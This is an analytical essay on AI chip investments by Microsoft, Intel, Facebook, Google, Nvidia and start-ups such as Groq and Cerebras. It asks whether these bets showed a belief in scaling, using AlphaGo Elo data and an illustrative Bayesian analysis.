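Bing used the extra speed to run larger networks. One of its networks for finding answers in web pages took 9 milliseconds on CPUs, even after the developers had shrunk it. Brainwave ran a version more than ten times as large in 0.85 milliseconds, and the larger version was more accurate. Microsoft was preparing for demand from people using its services, but it had also found that those services benefited from networks too large for CPUs to run in time.

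The argument about change was only partly right. Google's chips could still run its networks after they changed, although WIRED had written in 2016 that Google would have to build a new chip if they did. The networks' growth was a bigger problem for Brainwave, because each FPGA had room for only tens of millions of weights. That was plenty for Bing in 2017 but far too few for the language models that followed.

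Microsoft soon turned to fixed chips too. DatacenterDynamics, citing The Information, reported that the company had been developing one since 2019 to train large language models. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, January 2026) presents a chip built for inference, the job Brainwave had been designed to do. Microsoft may install more than a million of the Maia 200's successor, the Maia 300, in 2027, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026). InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that the Maia family will become the main inference system for Microsoft's own products.

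The FPGAs were still useful to Microsoft. By 2018 it had installed nearly a million of them, and they also handled its network traffic. WIRED had noted that Microsoft could turn a successful FPGA design into a dedicated chip. Intel did worse. It bought Altera, which made Microsoft's FPGAs, for $16.7 billion in 2015, and an Intel executive told WIRED that Microsoft was the reason. She predicted that a third of the servers at the major cloud companies would contain FPGAs by 2020. In 2025 Intel sold 51% of Altera in a deal that valued the company at $8.75 billion.

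### Intel tries again

In August 2016, Intel also bought Nervana, a company that designed chips only for neural networks. Naveen Rao had founded it in 2014 after working on neural networks at Qualcomm. *Intel Goes Into AI Chip Battle With Itself* (Hans, 2017) gives the price as $408 million, about the cost of 1,000 engineers for a year at the $400,000 each assumed earlier.

In October 2017 Intel announced what it called the industry's first chip for neural networks, though the TPU and Intel's own 80170 had come earlier. Intel expected the industry's annual revenue from AI to reach $46 billion by 2020. It planned separate Nervana chips for training and inference, so it expected both markets to grow.

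Intel abandoned both Nervana chips in early 2020. Fudzilla's *Intel dumps Nervana but nevermind* (2020) reports that they overlapped with two chips from Habana, an Israeli company that Intel had just bought for about $2 billion. Intel still believed in the market, since it had paid about five times as much for Habana as for Nervana. But Habana's chips struggled too. Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for them, in a year when Nvidia's data-centre sales exceeded $100 billion.

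### Facebook buys GPUs

Facebook took a much smaller technical risk. In December 2015 it presented Big Sur, a server it had designed to hold eight Nvidia GPUs, and gave the design away for others to copy. The processors were standard Nvidia products, although Hooker lists Big Sur alongside the TPU as specialised hardware. If neural networks had lost their appeal, Facebook could have used the servers for other work and would have had no chip design to write off.

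Facebook's engineers said that researchers could train networks twice as fast on Big Sur as on their previous system, and explore networks twice as large. They expected larger models to increase demand for computing, at least in research. Running trained networks also came to require an enormous amount of computing. LeCun, by then Facebook's chief AI scientist, reported in 2019 that its networks made 300 trillion predictions a day. Most came from fairly simple networks that ranked posts and advertisements, but each of the 2 to 3 billion photos that users uploaded each day also went through several image networks within two seconds.

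Facebook replaced Big Sur with a newer GPU server in 2017 and later designed its own inference chips. It correctly anticipated the demand and left Nvidia with most of the risk of designing a processor to meet it.

### Graphcore, Cerebras and Groq

Three start-ups founded around 2016 competed with Nvidia more directly. Like Brainwave, all three put much more memory on the chip to avoid slow memory outside it, but they expected their chips to do different kinds of work.

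Graphcore, in Bristol, designed a processor for both training and inference. Its founders thought that future networks would need calculations less regular than the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do best. Investors put about $700 million into the company and valued it at almost $2.8 billion in 2020. In 2022 it earned only $2.7 million in revenue and lost more than $200 million. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, less than investors had put in.

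Cerebras, in California, expected demand from larger models. To avoid exchanging data between chips, it made a single chip the size of a dinner plate, using almost an entire silicon wafer. For years it had few customers, and one firm in Abu Dhabi provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. Then it found that the same chip was very fast at inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from Cerebras, mainly for inference.

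Groq, which Jonathan Ross started after working on the TPU, focused on inference. Its chip had no outside memory for weights, which made response times short and predictable, but large language models had to be spread over hundreds of chips. The table shows how many of each company's early chips would be needed just to store a model with 70 billion weights, a common size by 2023, at one byte per weight.

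| Chip | Memory | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intel FPGA used by Brainwave, 2017 | 30 megabytes | 2,300 |
| Groq's first chip | 230 megabytes | 300 |
| Graphcore's first chip | 300 megabytes | 230 |
| Google's second TPU | 16 gigabytes, beside the chip | 5 |
| Cerebras's first chip | 18 gigabytes | 4 |

The comparison is rough, because on-chip memory is much faster than off-chip memory. It does show that a company could correctly predict enormous demand for inference but still design a chip poorly suited to the networks people later wanted to run.

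Groq's investors did well anyway, and the company had been right that fast inference would be valuable. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion, nearly three times the company's valuation three months earlier. Ross and other senior staff moved to Nvidia, while Groq remained a separate company under a new chief executive. The price was large for a start-up, but Nvidia's data-centre business took in that much about every 17 days in the autumn of 2026.

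### Expecting demand was not enough

Intel, Graphcore and Groq, like Google and Nvidia, expected neural networks to need far more computing. Suppose ten companies were building hardware for neural networks in 2016, nine of them expected demand to soar, and two succeeded. Both winners were probably among the nine, but so were at least seven of the eight losers. We could therefore infer very little from a company's success about whether it had foreseen demand better than the others.

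Other advantages explain the results better than foresight about demand does. Google had its own services to supply, so it did not have to persuade anyone to leave Nvidia. Nvidia had CUDA, cuDNN and income from gaming. Intel had money and factories, but researchers had already written their programs for Nvidia's GPUs. Foresight about demand was far from sufficient for success, but it was still necessary, as the chips of around 1990 show. Their makers had no large group of users who needed them.

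Betting on deep learning had also become common by 2016. Google announced the TPU in May of that year, after using it for about a year. Intel bought Nervana in August, Microsoft started Brainwave, and investors were beginning to finance Groq and Graphcore. All of them could see that Google had found a specialized chip worthwhile and that Nvidia's data-centre sales were rising. Someone who bet on deep learning at that point needed much less foresight than Google's planners did in 2013 or Huang did when he made cuDNN a priority.

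The decisions of 2013 to 2015 therefore better show what people expected before the evidence was widely available. Catapult is older, but in those years it was mainly a bet on search and networking. Facebook's server appeared at the very end of the period. Nervana is the closest match to Google and Nvidia, because Rao founded it in 2014, before either the TPU or cuDNN was released. He saw the opportunity almost as early as they did, but he didn't have Google's search engine to supply with chips or Nvidia's gaming sales to help pay for the next one.

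## Did these investments show a belief in scale?

By 2017 Google and Nvidia were both building machines that could train far larger networks than those of 2013. This doesn't prove that anyone approved the machines because they expected larger networks to work better. A company acting on only one of the three beliefs behind a purchase would probably behave as follows.

| Belief | What the company would build | What its people would say | Where the money would go |
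|---|---|---|---|
| Demand from use | Cheap inference chips, sized for present networks | Forecasts of users and requests | Mostly inference, growing with the number of requests |
| Demand from larger models | Training machines with many linked chips and spare memory | Bigger networks and more data keep giving better results | More and more computing for each network |
| Scaling hypothesis | The same training machines, as large as possible | Size is the main route to general intelligence | A few enormous networks |

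Real companies hold a mix of these beliefs, and hardware alone can't distinguish the last two. Companies' statements can, but those made before the growth of AI models became obvious are much better evidence, because afterward anyone who had worked on the hardware had a reason to remember expecting that growth.

### What Google's engineers said

In 2012, before the TPU project, Dean and his colleagues had already written that more weights or more training examples could greatly improve accuracy. In August 2017, in a keynote at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, Dean listed scale as one of the things that were new. He explained the reasoning more fully in 2019. He wrote that most of the ideas behind deep learning date from the 1960s to the 1990s, but computers then could run only very small problems. It took two more decades of faster processors to make the ideas useful.

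Someone could accept this explanation of why neural networks had begun to work and still doubt that the next thousandfold increase in computing would help as much as the last one.

Dean's 2019 account also connects larger networks to the first TPU, although the projection behind that chip assumed networks of a fixed size. DistBelief let Google train much larger networks on more data, and by the middle of 2012 they were much more accurate at recognising speech and images. Dean then assumed that this accuracy would lead people to use speech recognition far more, and he calls his assumptions "bold-but-still-plausible". So Google expected more demand because networks had already grown, even if nobody counted on them growing further.

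His other remarks support both answers. He calls speech "just the tip of the iceberg", meaning that Google saw uses for neural networks in many of its main products, which would create demand for hardware to run them. But he also reproduces an OpenAI chart of the computing used in the largest training runs, which grew far faster than Google's own production networks.

Dean also often said that the number of machine-learning papers was growing faster than Moore's law (Synced, 2018). More papers mean more researchers who want computing, whatever the size of their networks.

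In *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross*, Ross recalls that teams at Google came to need far more computing even without larger models. He says a team would at first spend all its computing on training. Once the network was good enough to release, training fell to 5% or 10% of the total, because inference grew enormously while training stayed the same. If training took 100 servers, inference would soon need 900 to 1,900 more. This is the clearest description of demand from use by anyone who worked on the TPU, but Ross gave it from memory in about 2024, and his company sold inference chips.

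### What Nvidia said

Huang's January 2016 essay is mostly about speed and adoption. He wrote that Nvidia had made training 50 times faster in three years and expected another tenfold gain in the next few. But he also described deep learning as training "billions of software-neurons and trillions of connections", far beyond AlexNet, which had 60 million weights. He may have been looking ahead, or just exaggerating.

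By October Huang was more explicit, writing that Ng and Nvidia's researchers had joined forces in 2012 after recognising that "the larger the network, or the bigger the brain, the more it can learn". Nvidia used almost the same words in its brochure that year. This oversimplifies what happened in 2012, because the partnership's largest network did worse than a smaller one. But the statement is good evidence of what Huang believed in 2016, or at least wanted customers to believe, because it predates the boom in large language models and plainly describes demand from larger models.

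Huang's essay does not come close to stating the scaling hypothesis. He describes separate networks trained for cars, factory robots, surveillance cameras and drug discovery. He expects progress to come partly from faster GPUs and partly from the experience that billions of devices will collect.

Slides from a keynote Nvidia gave around autumn 2017 cover both kinds of demand. One slide mentions 20 million servers for inference. Another, titled "Explosion of network complexity", shows image, speech and translation networks growing over several years, with increases of 10, 30 and 350 times. Nvidia measured complexity by multiplying the arithmetic a network needs by the memory speed it needs. This makes growth look faster, because a network that needs about 19 times as much of each counts as 350 times as complex. Even so, Nvidia's managers were telling customers before 2018 that networks were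 growing quickly and would need better hardware.

At a supercomputing conference in 2016, Huang also predicted that computing hardware was on the verge of a new curve of innovation like Moore's law, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia CEO's "Hyper-Moore's Law" Vision for Future Supercomputers*. Customers could use faster machines to train bigger networks or many more small ones.

In a letter that opens Nvidia's *Our Story* (2024), Huang writes that when the work began, no one knew how far deep learning would take the company "or how far it would scale". Successful people usually remember having been more certain than they were, so this admission deserves some weight, though it also makes Nvidia look brave. Huang could also have been unsure how far networks would scale while being fairly confident that the next few steps would be worthwhile.

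### AlphaGo on 48 TPUs

Ross traces his own belief in scale to one experiment with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind laboratory. AlphaGo chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. One network suggests moves to explore, and another estimates who is winning in the resulting positions. Each new position requires more network calculations, so a faster machine lets the program explore more in the time it has.

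One of Ross's last projects at Google was moving AlphaGo to TPUs. He says that when "the exact same software" ran on 170 GPUs and on 48 TPUs, the TPU version won 99 games out of 100. He concluded that more computing would produce better results, and that inference would come to need many chips working together. Groq therefore built links into its chips so that hundreds or thousands could work together on one request.

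His chip counts are about right. Silver (2016), the lead author of DeepMind's AlphaGo paper, describes a version with 176 GPUs and 1,202 CPUs. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) list 176 GPUs for the version that beat the European champion in October 2015, and 48 TPUs for the one that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

They rate the two versions at about 3,100 and 3,700 on the Elo scale. A player with a lead of *d* points on this scale has a winning chance of

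1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 600-point rating lead implies a 97% win rate, so 99 wins out of 100 would be believable for those two versions. But their software also differed. The TPU version had larger networks, which DeepMind had trained for longer and on better examples. Ross may be remembering an earlier test in which only the chips changed, but then the published ratings don't confirm his score.

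Silver's paper suggests what hardware can do by itself. DeepMind ran the same program on different numbers of machines, allowing two seconds per move. The number of CPUs rose along with the number of GPUs.

| GPUs | Elo rating | Gain over the row above | Expected wins against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,937 | | |
| 112 | 3,079 | 142 | 69% |
| 176 | 3,140 | 61 | 59% |
| 280 | 3,168 | 28 | 54% |

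Each addition of GPUs helped less than the one before. The gain per doubling fell from about 176 points between 64 and 112 GPUs to about 42 points between 176 and 280.

On convolutional networks like AlphaGo's, one TPU was about 25 times as fast as one of the K80 chips in Google's comparison. If AlphaGo's GPUs were similar to those chips, 48 TPUs were about seven times as fast as 170 GPUs, or 2.8 doublings in speed. At 176 points per doubling, the TPU version would be about 490 points stronger than the GPU version and win 94% of their games. At 42 points per doubling, it would be about 120 points stronger and win 66%.

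The true effect could be larger, because adding machines forces the program to divide its search, while a faster chip also returns each answer sooner. Ross was therefore right on his main point, that more computing made the same program play better, though better networks probably also contributed to his 99 wins.

The paper also includes a small test of network size. DeepMind varied the number of filters (pattern detectors) in each layer of the network that suggests moves, then played each version against the version with 192 filters.

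| Filters | Expert moves predicted correctly | Wins without search | Wins with search | Time per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 54.6% | 36% | 53% | 2.8 milliseconds |
| 192 | 55.4% | 50% | 50% | 4.8 milliseconds |
| 256 | 55.9% | 67% | 55% | 7.1 milliseconds |

The larger network clearly played better without search, but it lost most of its advantage with search, presumably because it took longer to evaluate each position and so fewer could be explored. Faster chips reduce that penalty, and the version that ran on TPUs did use 256 filters. Google had designed the TPU to serve existing networks, but it also helped make a larger one worthwhile.

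DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, is a reason not to credit the hardware too much. It ran on four TPUs and beat the 48-TPU version by 100 games to none. Silver and Hassabis attribute its greater strength to the change of algorithm. But some of the computing had moved from playing to training, which needed a lot because the program learned by playing millions of games against itself. If a game lasts 200 moves and each move takes 0.4 seconds, a million games would keep one machine busy for two and a half years.

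Ross's conclusion was about a kind of demand that the three beliefs leave out. Each answer can use more computing even when the network and the number of users don't grow. His conclusion can't explain why Google built the TPU, because AlphaGo moved to the chip at least two years after the project began.

### Explanations that do not need a belief in scale

The bets arguably showed a belief in scale. People at both companies wrote between 2012 and 2016 that larger networks learned more. Google linked its training chips tightly and kept making its pods much more powerful. Nvidia sold a computer for training and forecast that training would grow faster than inference. Each of these actions has another possible explanation, but a company that expected networks to stay the same size would have had little reason to take them all.

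Google's wish to save money and time nevertheless fully explains the first TPU. Google feared it would have to buy twice as many computers. Dean adds that even if Google could have afforded them, it would have needed time to pour concrete, arrange contracts for wind power and install everything. A chip that did the same work in existing buildings was attractive whether or not networks grew.

Once processors stopped improving quickly, almost any growth in demand became expensive. Dean says CPU performance doubled every two years between 2003 and 2010, and he expects future doublings to take 20 years. A service whose use grows by 40% a year needs 5.4 times as much computing after five years. If CPUs double in speed every two years, Google can serve the extra users by replacing old servers with the same number of new ones. If CPUs double in speed every 20 years, it needs about 4.5 times as many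 servers. Google's engineers could have the same expectations about neural networks in both cases but need a special chip only in the second.

Nvidia made the same argument to customers who had no interest in neural networks. In its 2016 brochure, the company announced the end of Moore's law for traditional computing on a page about supercomputers, next to a simulation of HIV.

The purchases may also have been small bets on demand that might never appear. Using the earlier illustrative figures, the first TPU was worth designing even if the demand had only about a 4% chance of appearing. If Ross is right about how his project began, Google acted much like an investor who puts small sums into several projects that are each unlikely to succeed.

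These explanations work less well for Google's training machines. Slow CPUs could explain why Google built some kind of training chip, and saving money could explain why it didn't buy GPUs instead, but neither explains why the pods grew so much faster than Google's typical network.

### Did the hardware create its own demand?

Google and Nvidia may have helped to cause the demand they were trying to predict. Hooker says a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She regards the GPU's usefulness for neural networks as a fluke, since its designers were thinking of games. She thinks specialised chips make it increasingly costly to pursue ideas that don't suit them.

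Suppose two research groups have equally good ideas and equal budgets. One group's idea consists of matrix multiplications and runs ten times as fast on a TPU, while the other's gains nothing from the chip. The first group can run ten times as many experiments. It will probably publish better results, other researchers will copy it, and they will all want TPUs. The demand for matrix multiplication that Google had planned for would then exist, but the chip itself would have created some of it. The SIGARCH article, by two engineers at Google DeepMind, describes the same loop, in which companies build ever more specialised chips for the algorithms that already run well on existing chips.

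If the available hardware strongly influenced which methods researchers pursued, later demand for that hardware is poor evidence that the planners understood scale. They might have made a lucky choice that led the field to develop methods suited to it.

The dates limit how much the loop can explain. AlexNet won its contest in 2012, before either company had made any hardware for deep learning, and Google's speech networks succeeded on ordinary CPUs. Hooker herself treats matrix multiplication as a safe target for chip designers because companies already used neural networks widely. The loop is more plausible as an explanation for later developments. When Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, they had GPUs and TPUs that handled the operations it needed very well.

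Some writers reject the idea that methods succeed only because they happen to suit the available hardware. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) argues, deliberately overstating the case, that successful methods adapt the same principles of learning to whatever machine is available. The brain runs on 10 to 20 watts and uses sparse, slow connections, while a GPU can use 700 watts or more and is best at multiplying large, full matrices. Yet brains and the networks run on GPUs often represent the world in similar ways, which would be a strange coincidence if hardware alone determined the result.

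If that is right, neural networks would probably have succeeded on other chips too. But the essay also argues that GPUs encourage networks with many unnecessary weights. On this view, Nvidia and Google may well have increased the amount of computing each learning machine needs, though they did not create the demand for such machines.

The influence also runs from researchers to chip designers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, because this gives manufacturers a market to build for. Similarly, the designers of Google's second TPU changed the chip to support batch normalisation.

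The SIGARCH article also presents the case that deep learning won fairly. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has argued that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power win in the end, and neural networks have done that very well. The article cites a finding that doubling the computing power reduces a network's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only about 5%. Ten doublings would therefore multiply the computing power by about 1,000 and cut the loss by about 40%. A sceptic would call that a poor return, but a believer in scale would reply that few other research programmes offer any return so reliably. Nobody at Google or Nvidia had such a figure when they made their decisions.

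### How outsiders read the bets

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya was shocked to hear Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, talk about the TPU. He could see no good reason for Google to build its own hardware, so he concluded that "they must know something that the rest of us don't know". He met Ross a few weeks later and backed him so quickly that he wrote the cheque before they had set up the company, Groq. Palihapitiya told this story on stage with Ross, when he still wanted people to buy Groq's products.

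Palihapitiya was right that Google had private information. It knew what neural networks would cost to run for hundreds of millions of users, and by 2016 it had used the TPU for about a year. But this information was about Google's own services, so it supported an investment in Groq only if many other companies would soon have the same problem. He could learn nothing from it about larger networks. He doesn't say which belief he attributed to Google, and he didn't need to choose one to invest.

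Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He wrote it after OpenAI enlarged an earlier design to train GPT-3, a language network with 175 billion weights. In his view, OpenAI researchers such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei believed the scaling hypothesis, and the people running Google's laboratories did not. He thought Google Brain, the company's main deep-learning group, was too practical for such an expensive gamble. He argued that DeepMind held a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which size matters but researchers must still invent the right algorithms.

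Branwen was judging from outside, and people within a laboratory can hold different opinions. Sutskever, for example, had worked at Google until 2015. Still, Branwen's argument points to a weakness in inferring beliefs from hardware. Google had some of the best training machines in the world but did not build GPT-3 first. If owning such machines were a reliable sign of believing the scaling hypothesis, Google should have been the obvious company to try building a model like it.

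### How far each purchase should move an observer

Bayes' rule can make such inferences more careful. The observer starts with a probability for each belief the company might have held, multiplies each probability by the chance that a company with that belief would have made the purchase, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 70% chance that a company expects demand only from use, a 24% chance that it expects demand from larger models but rejects the scaling hypothesis, and a 6% chance that it accepts the hypothesis. A company that expects demand only from use has a 50% chance of building an inference chip. Either other kind of company has a 60% chance, since it will also have to run its larger networks.

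The three products are 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35, 0.24 × 0.60 = 0.144 and 0.06 × 0.60 = 0.036. They add up to 0.53, and dividing each by that total gives 66%, 27% and 7%.

A training supercomputer is less common and is stronger evidence of what a company believes. Suppose the chance of building one is 10% for a company that expects demand only from the use of trained models, and 40% for the others.

| | Only demand from use | Larger models, without the scaling hypothesis | Scaling hypothesis |
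|---|---|---|---|
| Before any purchase | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| After an inference chip | 66% | 27% | 7% |
| After a training supercomputer | 37% | 51% | 13% |
| After both | 33% | 54% | 13% |

The inference chip barely changes the observer's beliefs, but the supercomputer makes larger models the most likely explanation. The ratio between the last two columns stays at four to one after either purchase.

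The result for the supercomputer depends heavily on the 10%, which may be too low for a company whose existing networks train as slowly as Google's did. If the figure were 30%, the supercomputer would lower the probability that the company expected only demand from use by just six percentage points, from 70% to 64%.

The two probabilities would be even closer for Nvidia, because it only needed customers who believed in larger networks. If Nvidia had a 35% chance of building such a machine without sharing that belief and a 40% chance if it did share it, the machine's existence would lower the probability that Nvidia didn't share the belief from 70% to 67%.

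A clear statement from an executive could be stronger evidence of a belief in scale than hardware is. Suppose an executive who accepts the scaling hypothesis has a 30% chance of publicly calling size the main route to general intelligence, and one who doesn't has a 2% chance. If a training supercomputer has already been counted as evidence, such a statement would raise the probability that the executive accepts the hypothesis from 13% to 68%. Without one, the probability would fall to about 9%. Dean's and Huang's known remarks about scale before 2018 fall short of such a statement.
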